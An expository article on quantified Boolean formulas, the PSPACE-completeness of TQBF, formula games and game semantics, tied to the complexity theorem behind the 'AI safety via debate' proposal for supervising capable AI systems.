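# True quantified Boolean formulas and PSPACE-complete games as models of adversarial argument

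## Logical formulas, quantifiers and limits on memory

A quantified Boolean formula is a statement about variables that can only be true or false, in which each variable is introduced by "there exists" or "for all". Every such statement is itself either true or false. Finding out which is a standard problem in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. One can also read the formula as a game in which two players take turns setting the variables, and many board games are just as hard to analyse.

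The subject also bears on AI safety. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors by having two of them argue against each other before a human judge. The paper takes its main theorem from this area of complexity theory, and understanding the theorem requires a little logic and a few definitions about time and memory.

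### Formulas and clauses

A Boolean variable has one of two values, true or false. NOT x, written ¬x, has the opposite value to x. The formula x AND y, written x ∧ y, is true when both variables are true, and x OR y, written x ∨ y, is true when at least one of them is. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is an OR of literals, and a formula in conjunctive normal form is an AND of clauses. It helps to think of each clause as a demand. The formula is true when the variables meet all the demands at once. For instance:

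(x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y)

The left clause is false only when x and y are both false, and the right clause is false only when both are true. So the formula is true exactly when x and y differ.

A satisfying assignment is a choice of values that makes a formula true, and SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* mentions practical uses such as checking whether the requirements for a conference schedule or a circuit board are consistent. Testing one assignment is easy, but n variables have 2ⁿ assignments, so testing them all soon becomes impractical as n grows.

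### Two quantifiers, and why their order matters

Putting ∃x ("there exists x") in front of a formula gives a statement that is true if the formula holds for at least one value of x. With ∀x ("for all x"), the formula must hold for both values, true and false. Krötzsch (2024), in *Polynomial Space*, defines both quantifiers by substituting true for x, then false for x, and joining the two results with OR for ∃ and AND for ∀. A quantified Boolean formula, or QBF, consists of a list of quantifiers, called the prefix, followed by a quantifier-free formula, called the matrix. The prefix covers every variable, so a QBF is either true or false. TQBF ("true quantified Boolean formulas") is the problem of deciding whether a QBF is true.

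With only ∃ in the prefix, the question is whether the matrix has a satisfying assignment, which is SAT again. With only ∀, it is whether the matrix holds come what may. Mixed prefixes are harder to think about, because their order matters. Take the matrix that means "x and y differ" and put the same two quantifiers before it in both orders:

∀x ∃y [(x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y)]

∃y ∀x [(x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y)]

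The formula ∀x∃y (x ≠ y) is true, because y can always be chosen as the opposite of x. The formula ∃y∀x (x ≠ y) is false, because it requires a single value of y that differs from both values of x. The value chosen for y may depend on x only if y is quantified after x. The order also matters in everyday language. "Some key opens every lock" implies "every lock has a key that opens it", but the second statement doesn't imply the first. Swapping two neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind doesn't change whether a formula is true.

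Adding a universal variable can also make a true formula false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example ∀x₁ ∃x₂ (x₁ ∨ x₂), which is true because x₂ can always be true. Adding a third variable to get ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ ((x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ x₃) makes the formula false, because x₃ may be false whatever the value of x₂.

Krötzsch's definition lets one unfold any QBF into a formula of ANDs and ORs without quantifiers or variables, but each quantifier doubles the length. A prefix of 50 variables therefore unfolds into 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) copies of the matrix. TQBF is hard because a short QBF can stand for an enormous calculation.

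### Time, memory and the classes from P to EXPTIME

Complexity theorists measure an algorithm by how the time or memory it needs grows with the length n of the input, taking the worst input of each length. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n. For an input of length 60, a machine that performs a billion steps a second takes under four millionths of a second for n² steps and more than 36 years for 2ⁿ. Theorists usually treat polynomial time as feasible and exponential time as infeasible. This convention is rough, since it counts an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps as feasible even though nobody could run it in practice.

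**P** is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether every candidate can have a different job, given who is qualified for which jobs. Jack Edmonds showed in 1965 that even a more general version can be solved in polynomial time, without trying every pairing.

**NP** is the class of problems whose "yes" answers come with a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of complexity theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone who receives the 300 names can quickly check all 44,850 pairs, but no known method finds the names significantly faster than trying every group of 300. A list of names proves that such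 a group exists, but no comparable list proves that none does.

With quantifiers, an NP question can be written as ∃x H(q, x), where q is the question, x is the certificate and H is the polynomial-time check. Here x is a whole string of bits, of at most polynomial length. Adding more quantifiers seems to give harder questions. The **polynomial hierarchy** consists of the classes of questions that place a fixed number of alternating quantifiers before such a check. Level Σ₂ contains questions of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), Σ₃ contains those of the form ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z), and so on. Each level Σₖ has a companion level Πₖ, whose quantifiers start with ∀.

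A holiday example from Irving and colleagues shows how the levels of the polynomial hierarchy arise. One person proposes Bali, another objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Asking whether there is a trip to which nobody can object is a Σ₂ sort of question, while asking whether there is a trip for which every objection has a good answer is a Σ₃ question.

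At any one level the number of quantifiers is the same for every input, however long. If the number may grow with the input, the result is **PSPACE**. This class is usually defined without quantifiers, as the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, in one children's game two players take turns naming cities. Each name must start with the last letter of the previous one, no name may be repeated, and the first player who gets stuck loses. To decide whether the starting player can force a win with a given list of 500 cities, an algorithm can try every continuation in turn. This may take longer than the age of the universe, but at any moment the algorithm only has to remember the current chain of at most 500 names and which alternatives it has already tried at each point. When it has finished with one continuation, it reuses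 the same memory for the next.

**EXPTIME** is the class of problems that can be solved in a number of steps exponential in some polynomial of n. Chess on an n by n board is the standard example. Each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 13 to the power n² arrangements. An algorithm can list them all, mark the checkmates, and work backwards to find which positions White can win. A game with no limit on its length can pass through exponentially many positions, so the method used for the city-name game, which stores only the current line of play, does not keep the memory small here.

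### What is proved about the chain

Each class contains the one before it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME

P lies inside NP because an algorithm that solves a problem outright needs no certificate. NP lies inside PSPACE because a machine with polynomial memory can try every certificate in turn, erasing each after use. A similar search shows that PSPACE contains the entire polynomial hierarchy. Every problem in PSPACE can be solved in exponential time, because a machine with s bits of memory has only about 2ˢ different states and would loop forever if it returned to one of them. If it halts, it must do so within about 2ˢ steps.

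The only strict inclusion proved in the chain is that P is smaller than EXPTIME. The proof uses a theorem that machines can solve more problems when given enough extra time. The theorem goes back to a 1965 paper by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns which, according to Computational Complexity's *Richard Stearns (1936-2026)* (2026), also gave the field its name. At least one of the three steps between P and EXPTIME must therefore be strict, but nobody has proved which. Most researchers believe that all three are. Nobody has proved whether the levels of the polynomial hierarchy differ from one another, or whether PSPACE contains problems outside them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main reason for expecting both is that otherwise formulas with any number of alternations would be no harder to decide than formulas with some fixed number k.

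*Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) made some progress toward separating P from PSPACE. It proved that any computation of t steps on the standard machine model can be simulated with only about √(t log t) memory. It follows that some problems solvable with memory proportional to n need almost n² steps. Separating P from PSPACE would require proving a lower bound of this kind for every power of n.

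In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has three literals. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT needs at least 2 to the power cn steps for some fixed c greater than 0. The new algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) runs faster than that bound for every c, but it still takes more than polynomial time, so it does not put 3-SAT in P. The following month Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. As of December 2026, P versus NP and P versus PSPACE are both open.

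### Reduction and completeness

Without proofs of separation, complexity theorists compare problems. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every input for A into an input for B with the same yes-or-no answer. Anyone who can solve B quickly can then solve A quickly by translating its input and solving B on the result.

The formula for "x and y differ" can be turned into a problem about dinner guests. There is one guest for each literal in each clause, so x and y come from the left clause and ¬x and ¬y from the right. Guests quarrel if they come from the same clause or contradict each other, as x and ¬x do. The host wants to invite two guests, one from each clause, who do not quarrel. The only ways to do this are to invite x with ¬y or y with ¬x, which correspond to the formula's two satisfying assignments. The same translation works for any formula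 in conjunctive normal form. If the formula has m clauses, a satisfying assignment makes at least one literal true in each, and inviting one such guest per clause gives m guests who do not quarrel. Conversely, any m guests who do not quarrel must come from different clauses and never contradict each other, so making their literals true satisfies the formula. Mathematicians call the dinner problem INDEPENDENT SET. The small standard parts used to build such translations, here a quarrelling group for each clause, are called gadgets.

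A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that 3-SAT is NP-complete, and tens of thousands of NP-complete problems are now known. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved in 1973 that TQBF is PSPACE-complete, so a fast algorithm for TQBF would likewise give fast algorithms for everything in PSPACE.

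PSPACE is defined by memory use, but reductions within it must be fast. Minea (2019), in *PSPACE-Completeness. Games*, explains that a translation should be easy, whereas a modest increase in memory can increase the time exponentially. A reduction with polynomial memory and unlimited time could solve the original problem itself, then output any input for the target problem that has the same answer. Almost every problem in PSPACE would then count as complete, which would make the term meaningless.

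### Why the board has to grow

These definitions describe growth, so they are informative only for problems with infinitely many inputs. Go on the ordinary 19 by 19 board has finitely many. Each of its 361 points is empty, black or white, which gives at most 3³⁶¹ arrangements, roughly 10¹⁷². A program could look up the winner for each arrangement in a finite table, and the number of steps would have a fixed upper limit. This technically puts Go in P, although nobody could ever write the table down. The search for 300 mutual friends is also in P, because trying all groups of 300 among n users takes about n³⁰⁰ steps, which is a polynomial. In the NP-complete version, the size of the group is part of the input.

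To study the complexity of Go or chess, one has to consider n by n boards for every n and allow any starting position. The usual hardness proofs lay out a formula as a position on the board, but the empty board gives only one question for each n and has nowhere to put a formula. These results describe how hard the worst positions become as boards grow. They don't show whether a particular position on a 19 by 19 board is hard.

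An argument between two parties resembles such a game, with moves, replies and an end, and checking it is as hard as deciding TQBF. East Carolina University's *PSPACE-Complete Problems* observes that if NP were equal to PSPACE, every true QBF would have short, easily checked evidence for its truth, and nobody knows what that evidence could look like. The obvious candidate is a table with a response to each setting of the "for all" variables, but with 50 of those variables it has 2⁵⁰ lines.

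A debate gives the judge one line of argument and counterargument, short enough to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) restates the theorem of Irving and colleagues in its current form, that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited ability and the judge works in polynomial time. The theorem assumes best play on both sides. In practice, the judge has a transcript and doesn't know how skilled the debaters are, so the theorem doesn't establish when winning the argument shows that the claim is true.

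## How a quantified formula is played as a game

A debater can win because the claim is true or because the opponent made a mistake. Quantified Boolean formulas help separate the two, because one can prove that a formula is true exactly when the player defending it has a strategy that wins against every possible play by the opponent.

### From the formula to the moves

Before play can start, all the quantifiers have to stand at the front. Formulas don't always come that way:

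∃x₁ ∀x₂ [(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ ∃x₃ ((x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃))]

The left clause doesn't contain x₃, so moving ∃x₃ to the front leaves the truth of the formula unchanged. The same move works in general, with two precautions. If two quantifiers share a letter, one of the variables needs a new name first. And a quantifier that moves out past a NOT changes its kind, because "not for all" means "for some, not". The example becomes

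∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ [(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)]

which is the formula that Barbosa (2018), in *Other PSPACE-complete problems*, uses to introduce the game. The Existential player sets the "there exists" variables and wants the matrix to come out true. The Universal player sets the "for all" variables and wants it false. They move in the order of the prefix, and each sees every earlier move. Once all the variables have values, evaluating the matrix settles who has won. Logicians also call the players Eloise and Abelard, which at least settles the pronouns.

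The players alternate in this prefix, but they don't have to. A prefix that starts ∃x ∃y gives the Existential player two moves in a row. Many proofs are simpler if the turns strictly alternate, so one inserts a dummy variable, as in ∃x ∀d ∃y, and leaves d out of the matrix. The Universal player still sets d, but the choice does not affect the outcome. One dummy between adjacent quantifiers of the same kind is enough, so the prefix at most doubles in length.

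### Eight plays and twelve strategies

Three variables allow eight plays:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | False clauses | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ | Universal |
| true | true | false | none | Existential |
| true | false | true | none | Existential |
| true | false | false | x₂ ∨ x₃ | Universal |
| false | true | true | ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ | Universal |
| false | true | false | none | Existential |
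| false | false | true | x₁ ∨ x₂ | Universal |
| false | false | false | x₁ ∨ x₂, x₂ ∨ x₃ | Universal |

A strategy is a rule that fixes a player's moves in advance for everything the opponent might do, and a winning strategy wins every play in which the player follows it. The Existential player chooses a value for x₁ and a rule for x₃. There are four possible rules for x₃: always true, always false, the same as x₂, or the opposite of x₂. The Existential player therefore has 2 × 4 = 8 strategies. The Universal player only needs a rule for setting x₂ based on x₁, so he has four.

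Only one of the twelve strategies always wins. If the Existential player sets x₁ false, the Universal player can set x₂ false and make the first clause fail, so the four Existential strategies that start this way can all be beaten. If she sets x₁ true, the first clause holds whatever follows, and the other two clauses together require x₃ to differ from x₂. Her winning strategy is therefore to set x₁ true and x₃ to the opposite of x₂. Her other three rules for x₃ each lose to some value of x₂. None of the Universal player's four strategies always wins, because each loses to the Existential player's winning strategy.

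Changing the last clause from (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) to (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) makes the formula false. If the Universal player sets x₂ false, the last two clauses reduce to x₃ and ¬x₃, which cannot both be true. He therefore wins whatever the Existential player does, as Barbosa points out.

The first formula is true, and the Existential player wins three of its eight plays. The second is false, but she wins four of its eight plays, the four in which x₂ is true. If both players chose their moves by coin toss, she would be more likely to win on the false formula than on the true one. How often a side wins is therefore poor evidence about the formula unless the opponent plays well.

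### Truth and winning strategies

For every QBF, as in both examples, the Existential player has a winning strategy if the formula is true, and the Universal player has one if it is false. The proof is by induction on the number of quantifiers.

If a formula has no quantifiers, there are no moves to make. The matrix contains only the constants true and false, and the Existential player wins if it evaluates to true and loses otherwise. Now suppose the claim holds for all formulas with n − 1 quantifiers, and consider a formula with n quantifiers whose first variable is x. Setting x to either true or false leaves a formula with n − 1 quantifiers.

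- If the formula starts with ∃x and is true, at least one of the two remaining formulas is true. The Existential player picks the value that leads to it and has a winning strategy from there.
- If it starts with ∃x and is false, both remaining formulas are false, and the Universal player has a winning strategy whichever value she picks.
- If it starts with ∀x and is true, both remaining formulas are true. The Existential player waits to see which value he picks and then follows her winning strategy for the formula he has left her.
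- If it starts with ∀x and is false, at least one remaining formula is false, and the Universal player picks the value that leads to it.

The players cannot both have winning strategies, because if they played those strategies against each other, both would have to win. So the Existential player has a winning strategy if and only if the formula is true.

The proof also shows that one of the two players always has a winning strategy. Game theorists call this property determinacy, and AIhub (2022) attributes it to the game having no draws and a finite number of rounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, Ernst Zermelo knew in 1913 that all such finite games are determined. David Gale and Frank Stewart showed in 1953 that the result extends to games without a fixed limit on length, provided that every play is won after finitely many moves. They also showed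 that some infinite games are not determined.

Determinacy also requires that the players see each other's moves. The encyclopedia describes a game in which the Universal player secretly chooses 0 or 1, and the Existential player then chooses 0 or 1 and wins if the numbers match. Every play has a winner, but neither player has a winning strategy, because each choice loses to one of the opponent's. The third case of the proof fails here because the Existential player cannot see the Universal player's value before she chooses. This game also differs from one in which she moves first. In the formula ∃y ∀x (x = y), he sees her number before he chooses his own, so he has a winning strategy.

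### Moves as functions

The winning strategy in the first example consists of the constant "true" for x₁ and the function ¬x₂ for x₃. Putting both into the matrix gives

(true ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₂)

which holds for either value of x₂. Functions that replace existential variables in this way are Skolem functions, named after the logician Thoralf Skolem. A QBF is true exactly when one can replace each existential variable with a function of the universal variables to its left and get a matrix that holds however the universal variables are set. The long alternation of quantifiers thus turns into a single claim, that there are functions that work for all values.

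The Existential player can see both x₁ and x₂ when she chooses x₃, but she loses nothing by making x₃ depend only on x₂, because she can work out her own earlier moves from her strategy. Letting x₃ depend on both would give 2 × 2⁴ = 32 strategies instead of 8, since she would choose x₁ and a value of x₃ for each of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂. The extra strategies differ only in what they prescribe after a value of x₁ that she would not have chosen.

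An example from *Reasoning with Quantified Boolean Formulas* shows how the order of the prefix limits these functions:

∃b ∀a ∃c [(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c)]

Here the Universal player wins by giving a the same value as b. If b is true, he sets a true, and the last two clauses require c to be both true and false. If b is false, he sets a false, and the first clause fails. If ∀a is moved to the front, the Existential player wins instead, because b may now depend on a. The winning strategy is to set b to the opposite of a and c to the same value as a.

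Skolem functions can be written out as a full table of responses, but the table can be far too long to serve as evidence that a QBF is true.

### Solving the game backwards

The inductive proof also gives a method for finding the winner, which is to work backwards from the last move to the first. In the first example, four positions can arise before the Existential player sets x₃. She can win from all of them except the one where x₁ and x₂ are both false. One move earlier, the Universal player loses if x₁ is true, because she can win whichever value he gives x₂, but if x₁ is false he wins by setting x₂ false. She should therefore start by setting x₁ true. With the altered last clause, she wins from the positions with x₂ true and loses from those with x₂ false, so he wins by setting x₂ false, whatever her opening move.

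In *Savitch's Theorem, PSPACE, PSPACE-Completeness*, Bun (2023) writes this as a recursive algorithm. If the formula starts with ∃x, the algorithm removes the quantifier and runs itself on the rest twice, once with x set to false and once with x set to true, and it accepts if either run accepts. For ∀x, it accepts only if both do. When no quantifiers remain, it evaluates the matrix.

As in the city-name game, the second run can reuse the memory of the first. The algorithm is never more than n levels deep for a formula with n variables. If it stores a simplified copy of the formula at every level, as in Bun's analysis, it needs memory proportional to m × n, where m is the length of the formula. If it instead keeps one copy of the formula, a list of the current values, and the result of the first run at each level, it needs memory proportional only to the length of the input. Either version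 shows that TQBF is in PSPACE. Proving that every other problem in PSPACE reduces to TQBF takes a separate construction.

The algorithm can take a long time because there are 2ⁿ plays. With 100 variables, the list of current values has only 100 entries, but going through all the plays at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years. The algorithm can skip the second run when the first has settled the question, though for some formulas this saves no work. In the first example, it needs only three of the eight plays if it tries "true" before "false".

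Checking every strategy would take far more work than checking every play. With ten strictly alternating variables, starting with ∃, there are 1,024 plays, but the Existential player has 2³¹ strategies, more than two billion.

### Hintikka's games: winning as truth

The idea of explaining quantifiers by who gets to choose is older than complexity theory. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce explained the difference between "every" and "some" this way in an 1898 lecture. In the late 1950s the logician Leon Henkin used a game to interpret sentences with infinitely many quantifiers, where removing the quantifiers one at a time would never end. Soon afterwards the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka extended the game to "and", "or" and "not".

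The formula game stops once the variables have values, but Hintikka's rules let play continue inside the matrix. At an AND, the Universal player chooses which part to go on with, and at an OR the Existential player chooses. At a NOT the players swap roles. In a matrix in conjunctive normal form, the Universal player picks a clause, the Existential player picks a literal in it, and she wins if that literal is true. If x₁ and x₂ are true and x₃ is false in the first example, all three clauses hold, so she can point to a true literal whichever clause he picks. If all three variables are true, he can win by picking the last clause, ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃, which has no true literal. If he picks the first clause instead, she points to x₁ and wins, even though the matrix is false. Under best play, though, the longer game has the same winner as the original, and the referee has to look up only one literal.

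Hintikka (2014) writes in *Language-Games as a Focal Notion in Language Theory* that truth means the verifier has a strategy that is sure to win, not that the verifier wins a play of the game. He thought that Peirce had the idea of the game but lacked the concept of a strategy, which game theory supplied only later.

The same definition covers sentences about the world, where the players choose objects instead of truth values. Hintikka (1998) calls the players Myself and Nature. Myself tries to verify the sentence against a hostile opponent and wins if play ends in a true primitive sentence. *Dialogue Semantics Versus Game-Theoretical Semantics* (Saarinen 1981) gives the example "there is a UCLA linebacker who weighs over 250 pounds", which one verifies by finding such a person. With infinitely many objects, the proof that winning strategies match truth needs the axiom of choice, because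 the Existential player may have to select a strategy for each object her opponent could name, rather than for just two truth values.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the story about seeking and finding, because Nature's motives are irrelevant and nothing in the formal game corresponds to seeking. It suggests thinking of a winning strategy as a kind of proof that the sentence is true. That reading also suits the formula game, where the only things to find are truth values.

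### Lorenzen's dialogues: winning as validity

The German logician Paul Lorenzen started from argument rather than truth. In *Lógica y agón*, a Spanish translation of a 1958 lecture, Lorenzen (2024) recalls that Greek logic grew out of attempts to set rules for verbal contests, and complains that modern logic has become a game of solitaire. He proposed returning to two players, a proponent who asserts something and an opponent who may challenge it. An assertion then means only the obligations it creates. For example, whoever asserts "if A then B" has to defend B once the other player asserts A.

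The proponent can make some assertions without risk. One example is "if x implies y, then, if y implies z, x implies z". By the time the proponent has to defend z, the opponent has had to assert x, "x implies y" and "y implies z", and is therefore committed to z, so the proponent only needs to repeat what the opponent has already shown. This works whatever x, y and z stand for, which is what Lorenzen means by logical validity. The later standard version of the game includes this idea as a rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) calls the copy-cat rule. Under this rule, the proponent may state an elementary sentence only after the opponent has stated it.

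Saarinen plays "p or not p" under both Hintikka's and Lorenzen's rules. If p is "it is raining", the Existential player in Hintikka's game looks out of the window and picks the true half, so her strategy depends on the weather. In Lorenzen's dialogue, neither player checks the weather. The proponent says that it is not raining, and the opponent challenges this by saying that it is. The proponent then goes back to the original question and says that it is raining, which the opponent has just granted, so the proponent wins whatever the weather. A winning strategy in Hintikka's game shows that a sentence is true in a given situation, while one in Lorenzen's shows that it is true in every situation.

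The formula game is of the same kind as Hintikka's, because a QBF is true or false without needing an interpretation. Its quantifiers can still express validity. For example, p ∨ ¬p is valid in ordinary logic exactly when the QBF ∀p (p ∨ ¬p) is true, and in the game on that QBF the Universal player chooses the truth value of p.

The rules of the dialogue determine which sentences are valid. If they don't allow a second answer to the first question, the proponent loses "p or not p", and the valid sentences are those of intuitionistic logic, which rejects the principle that every statement is either true or false. Lorenzen noted that the rules give classical logic if the proponent may withdraw an earlier assertion and use everything the opponent has revealed. He thought this turned a fight into a joint search for the truth.

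In Lorenzen's games, too, winning once is different from having a winning strategy. The encyclopedia's example is the sentence "p, and if p then p", which is not valid. If the opponent challenges the second half, the proponent wins. The opponent should instead ask for the first half, which the proponent cannot state because nobody has granted p. Critics found it odd to call choosing one half an attack, since it spares the proponent from defending the other. Krabbe, in *Dialogue Logic Restituted*, agrees that "challenge" is the better word, but replies that the opponent can save the other half for another round.

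Krabbe also adapts a scale of what a proponent may have achieved. The weakest result is to win one line of argument, and the next is to win every line that the actual opponent can think of. The three stronger results are winning strategies, first against anyone who grants what this opponent granted, then against anyone who grants what the whole company accepts, and finally against anyone, whatever they grant. Krabbe finds nothing wrong with the lower results. Meeting all of an opponent's challenges is a legitimate, rational way to win a discussion, though it falls short of a proof. The fallacy is claiming a higher result than one has reached, as when someone who has answered this opponent's objections announces a proof.

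## Why every polynomial-space problem becomes a quantified formula

The recursive algorithm shows that TQBF is in PSPACE. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved the other half of completeness in 1973 by finding, for any problem in PSPACE, a fast way to translate each input into a QBF that is true exactly when the answer is yes. The version below follows Bun.

### A computation as a path

A program's configuration at any moment consists of the contents of its memory, its current position in memory, and its next instruction. A string of m bits can represent the configuration, and if the memory is polynomial in the length of the input, so is m. Each step takes the program from one configuration to the next. For example, a two-bit counter goes through 00, 01, 10 and 11, then returns to 00.

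We can make the program erase its memory before it answers yes, so that there is only one accepting configuration. The program then answers yes exactly when a path leads from the starting configuration, which contains the input, to the accepting one. If there is a path, cutting out any loops leaves one with fewer than 2ᵐ steps, because there are only 2ᵐ configurations.

Let R₀(a, b) be a formula that is true when b equals a or follows it in one step, where a and b are each m variables. For the counter, b follows a when their right-hand bits differ and their left-hand bits differ exactly if the right-hand bit of a is 1. Larger programs need longer formulas, but each step changes the memory only where the machine is working, so R₀ is an AND of small conditions, a few for each memory cell. Its length is roughly proportional to m. Cook used the same idea in his 1971 proof about SAT.

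### Writing both halves, and the repair

Now let Rᵢ(a, b) be true when a path of at most 2ⁱ steps leads from a to b. Any such path has a midpoint c with at most 2ⁱ⁻¹ steps on either side, which suggests the definition

Rᵢ(a, b) = ∃c [Rᵢ₋₁(a, c) ∧ Rᵢ₋₁(c, b)]

This is correct, but it contains Rᵢ₋₁ twice, so the formula doubles in length at every level. R₂₀, which covers about a million steps, contains 1,048,576 copies of R₀. The formula is then as long as a full record of the run, and writing it down takes as long as running the program. It also has no universal quantifiers, so if one could write it briefly, every problem in PSPACE would reduce to SAT, and NP would equal PSPACE.

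The repair is to write Rᵢ₋₁ once and let a universally quantified pair (x, y) stand for either half:

Rᵢ(a, b) = ∃c ∀x ∀y [((x = a ∧ y = c) ∨ (x = c ∧ y = b)) → Rᵢ₋₁(x, y)]

The pair (x, y) ranges over all pairs of configurations, but the implication holds automatically unless the pair is (a, c) or (c, b). For those two pairs, Rᵢ₋₁ has to be true, which is the same condition as in the version with two copies.

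Each level now adds a block of fixed size, with 3m variables for c, x and y and four comparisons between m-bit strings. For a program with 100-bit configurations, each level adds 300 variables and 400 single-bit comparisons. Twenty levels add 6,000 variables and 8,000 comparisons to one copy of R₀. Writing out both halves at every level would take about 105 million variables for the midpoints alone.

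| Steps covered | Copies of R₀ with both halves written out | Blocks added to one copy of R₀ after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 |

A program with m-bit configurations needs at most m levels, so the whole formula's length is roughly proportional to m², which is polynomial in the length of the input. To finish the translation, we substitute the starting and accepting configurations for the outermost a and b and move the quantifiers to the front. Each ∃ stays ∃ and each ∀ stays ∀, because Rᵢ₋₁ is to the right of the arrow and not under a NOT.

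The matrix is not yet in conjunctive normal form. The standard way to convert it is to give each intermediate result its own variable, a technique that *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) uses for a related purpose. If z stands for x ∨ y, the clauses (¬x ∨ z), (¬y ∨ z) and (x ∨ y ∨ ¬z) force z to have the right value. The new variables go at the end of the prefix, quantified with ∃, and no clause needs more than three literals.

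The proof never uses the fact that a configuration has only one successor, so it also works for machines that may guess. Any problem that such a machine solves with polynomial memory therefore reduces to TQBF and so lies in PSPACE. Walter Savitch had already proved in 1970, also using midpoints, that these problems lie in PSPACE. The corresponding question for polynomial time is P versus NP.

### The midpoint game

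The resulting QBF can be played as a game, which *Lecture 29*, from a course at the University of Washington, describes. The Existential player claims there is a path from s to t. She names a midpoint, and the Universal player picks the half he doubts, which becomes the new pair (s, t). After 20 rounds, a claim about a million steps has been reduced to a claim about one step, which anyone can check.

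If there is a path, she wins by always naming its midpoint, because both halves exist. If there is no path, at least one half has no path whatever midpoint she names, and he wins by picking that half. Suppose a fault stops the counter's left-hand bit from changing, so that 00 leads only to 01, and 01 leads only back to 00. She claims that the counter gets from 00 to 11 within four steps and names 01 as the midpoint. He picks the second half, from 01 to 11. Whatever she names next, one of the two remaining steps is impossible, and he picks that one.

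In the formula above, the Universal player sets all the bits of x and y, and he loses at once if he writes a pair that is not one of the halves. *Lecture 29* reduces his move to a single bit, and the Existential player must then copy out the ends of the half he chose.

### What completeness does and does not establish

Because TQBF is PSPACE-complete, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would make P equal to PSPACE, and therefore also to NP. No one has proved that P and PSPACE differ, so such an algorithm has not been ruled out.

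The main recent progress is Williams's 2025 simulation, which runs any t-step computation with about √(t log t) memory. The best general result before it, from the 1970s, needed about t/log t. Constants aside, a run of 2⁴⁰ steps (about a trillion) used to need 27 billion cells of memory and now needs under seven million. The simulation implies a lower bound of almost n² steps, but this gives little for TQBF, because the midpoint construction turns an input of length n into a formula of length about n². The resulting bound for TQBF is only about one step per symbol of the formula, which any algorithm that reads its whole input needs anyway.

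Completeness also concerns the worst formulas as their length grows, so a small formula can be easy even if its game has many plays. With four-bit configurations, the proof's construction gives a QBF with 48 variables, not counting those added to shorten the clauses. The game on it has 2⁴⁸ plays, about 281 trillion, but the question is only whether a machine with 16 configurations gets from one of them to another, which anyone can work out by hand. The proof also doesn't show that typical formulas are hard. The formulas it produces are unusual because most of their length goes into comparing strings, and a method that fails on them may work well on formulas that people write for other purposes.

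### Restrictions that make the problem easy

Aspvall, Plass and Tarjan showed in 1979 that one can decide a QBF with at most two literals per clause in time proportional to its length. The clause p ∨ q means that if p is false, q must be true, and if q is false, p must be true. One can draw these implications as arrows between literals and follow them. For the matrix "x and y differ", arrows run from x to ¬y and back, so the value of either variable fixes the other. The formula is true with the prefix ∀x ∃y, because y can be chosen to differ from x, but false with ∃y ∀x, because the Universal player sets x last and can make it equal to y.

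Otherwise, such a formula is false if and only if arrows lead from an existential literal to its negation and back, or from one universal literal to a different one.

With three literals per clause, the problem is PSPACE-complete again. *On the Exact Complexity of Evaluating Quantified k-CNF* (Calabro, Impagliazzo and Paturi, 2012) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for clauses of any length if each clause has at most one existential literal.

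SAT becomes tractable when the clauses can be laid out in a row so that only a few variables link the left part to the right part at any point. TQBF remains PSPACE-complete under the same restriction, as Grigorjew and Lampis (2026) point out in *d-QBF with Few Existential Variables Revisited*. They study a restriction that does help, in which the formula has only k existential variables and the clauses have bounded length. A 2024 algorithm by Eriksson and colleagues solves such formulas in time polynomial in their length multiplied by about 2 to the power 2ᵏ. That factor is about four billion for k = 5 and more than 10¹⁹ for k = 6.

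### Playing the variables in any order

Many board games are freer than the game on a QBF, because either player may take any empty space. *Complexity of Unordered CNF Games* (Rahman and Watson, 2018) studies formula games of this kind. On each turn, a player chooses any remaining variable and gives it either value. One player tries to make the formula true, and the other tries to make it false. Deciding who can force a win is PSPACE-complete with five literals per clause and takes linear time with two. Rahman and Watson left the cases of three and four literals open.

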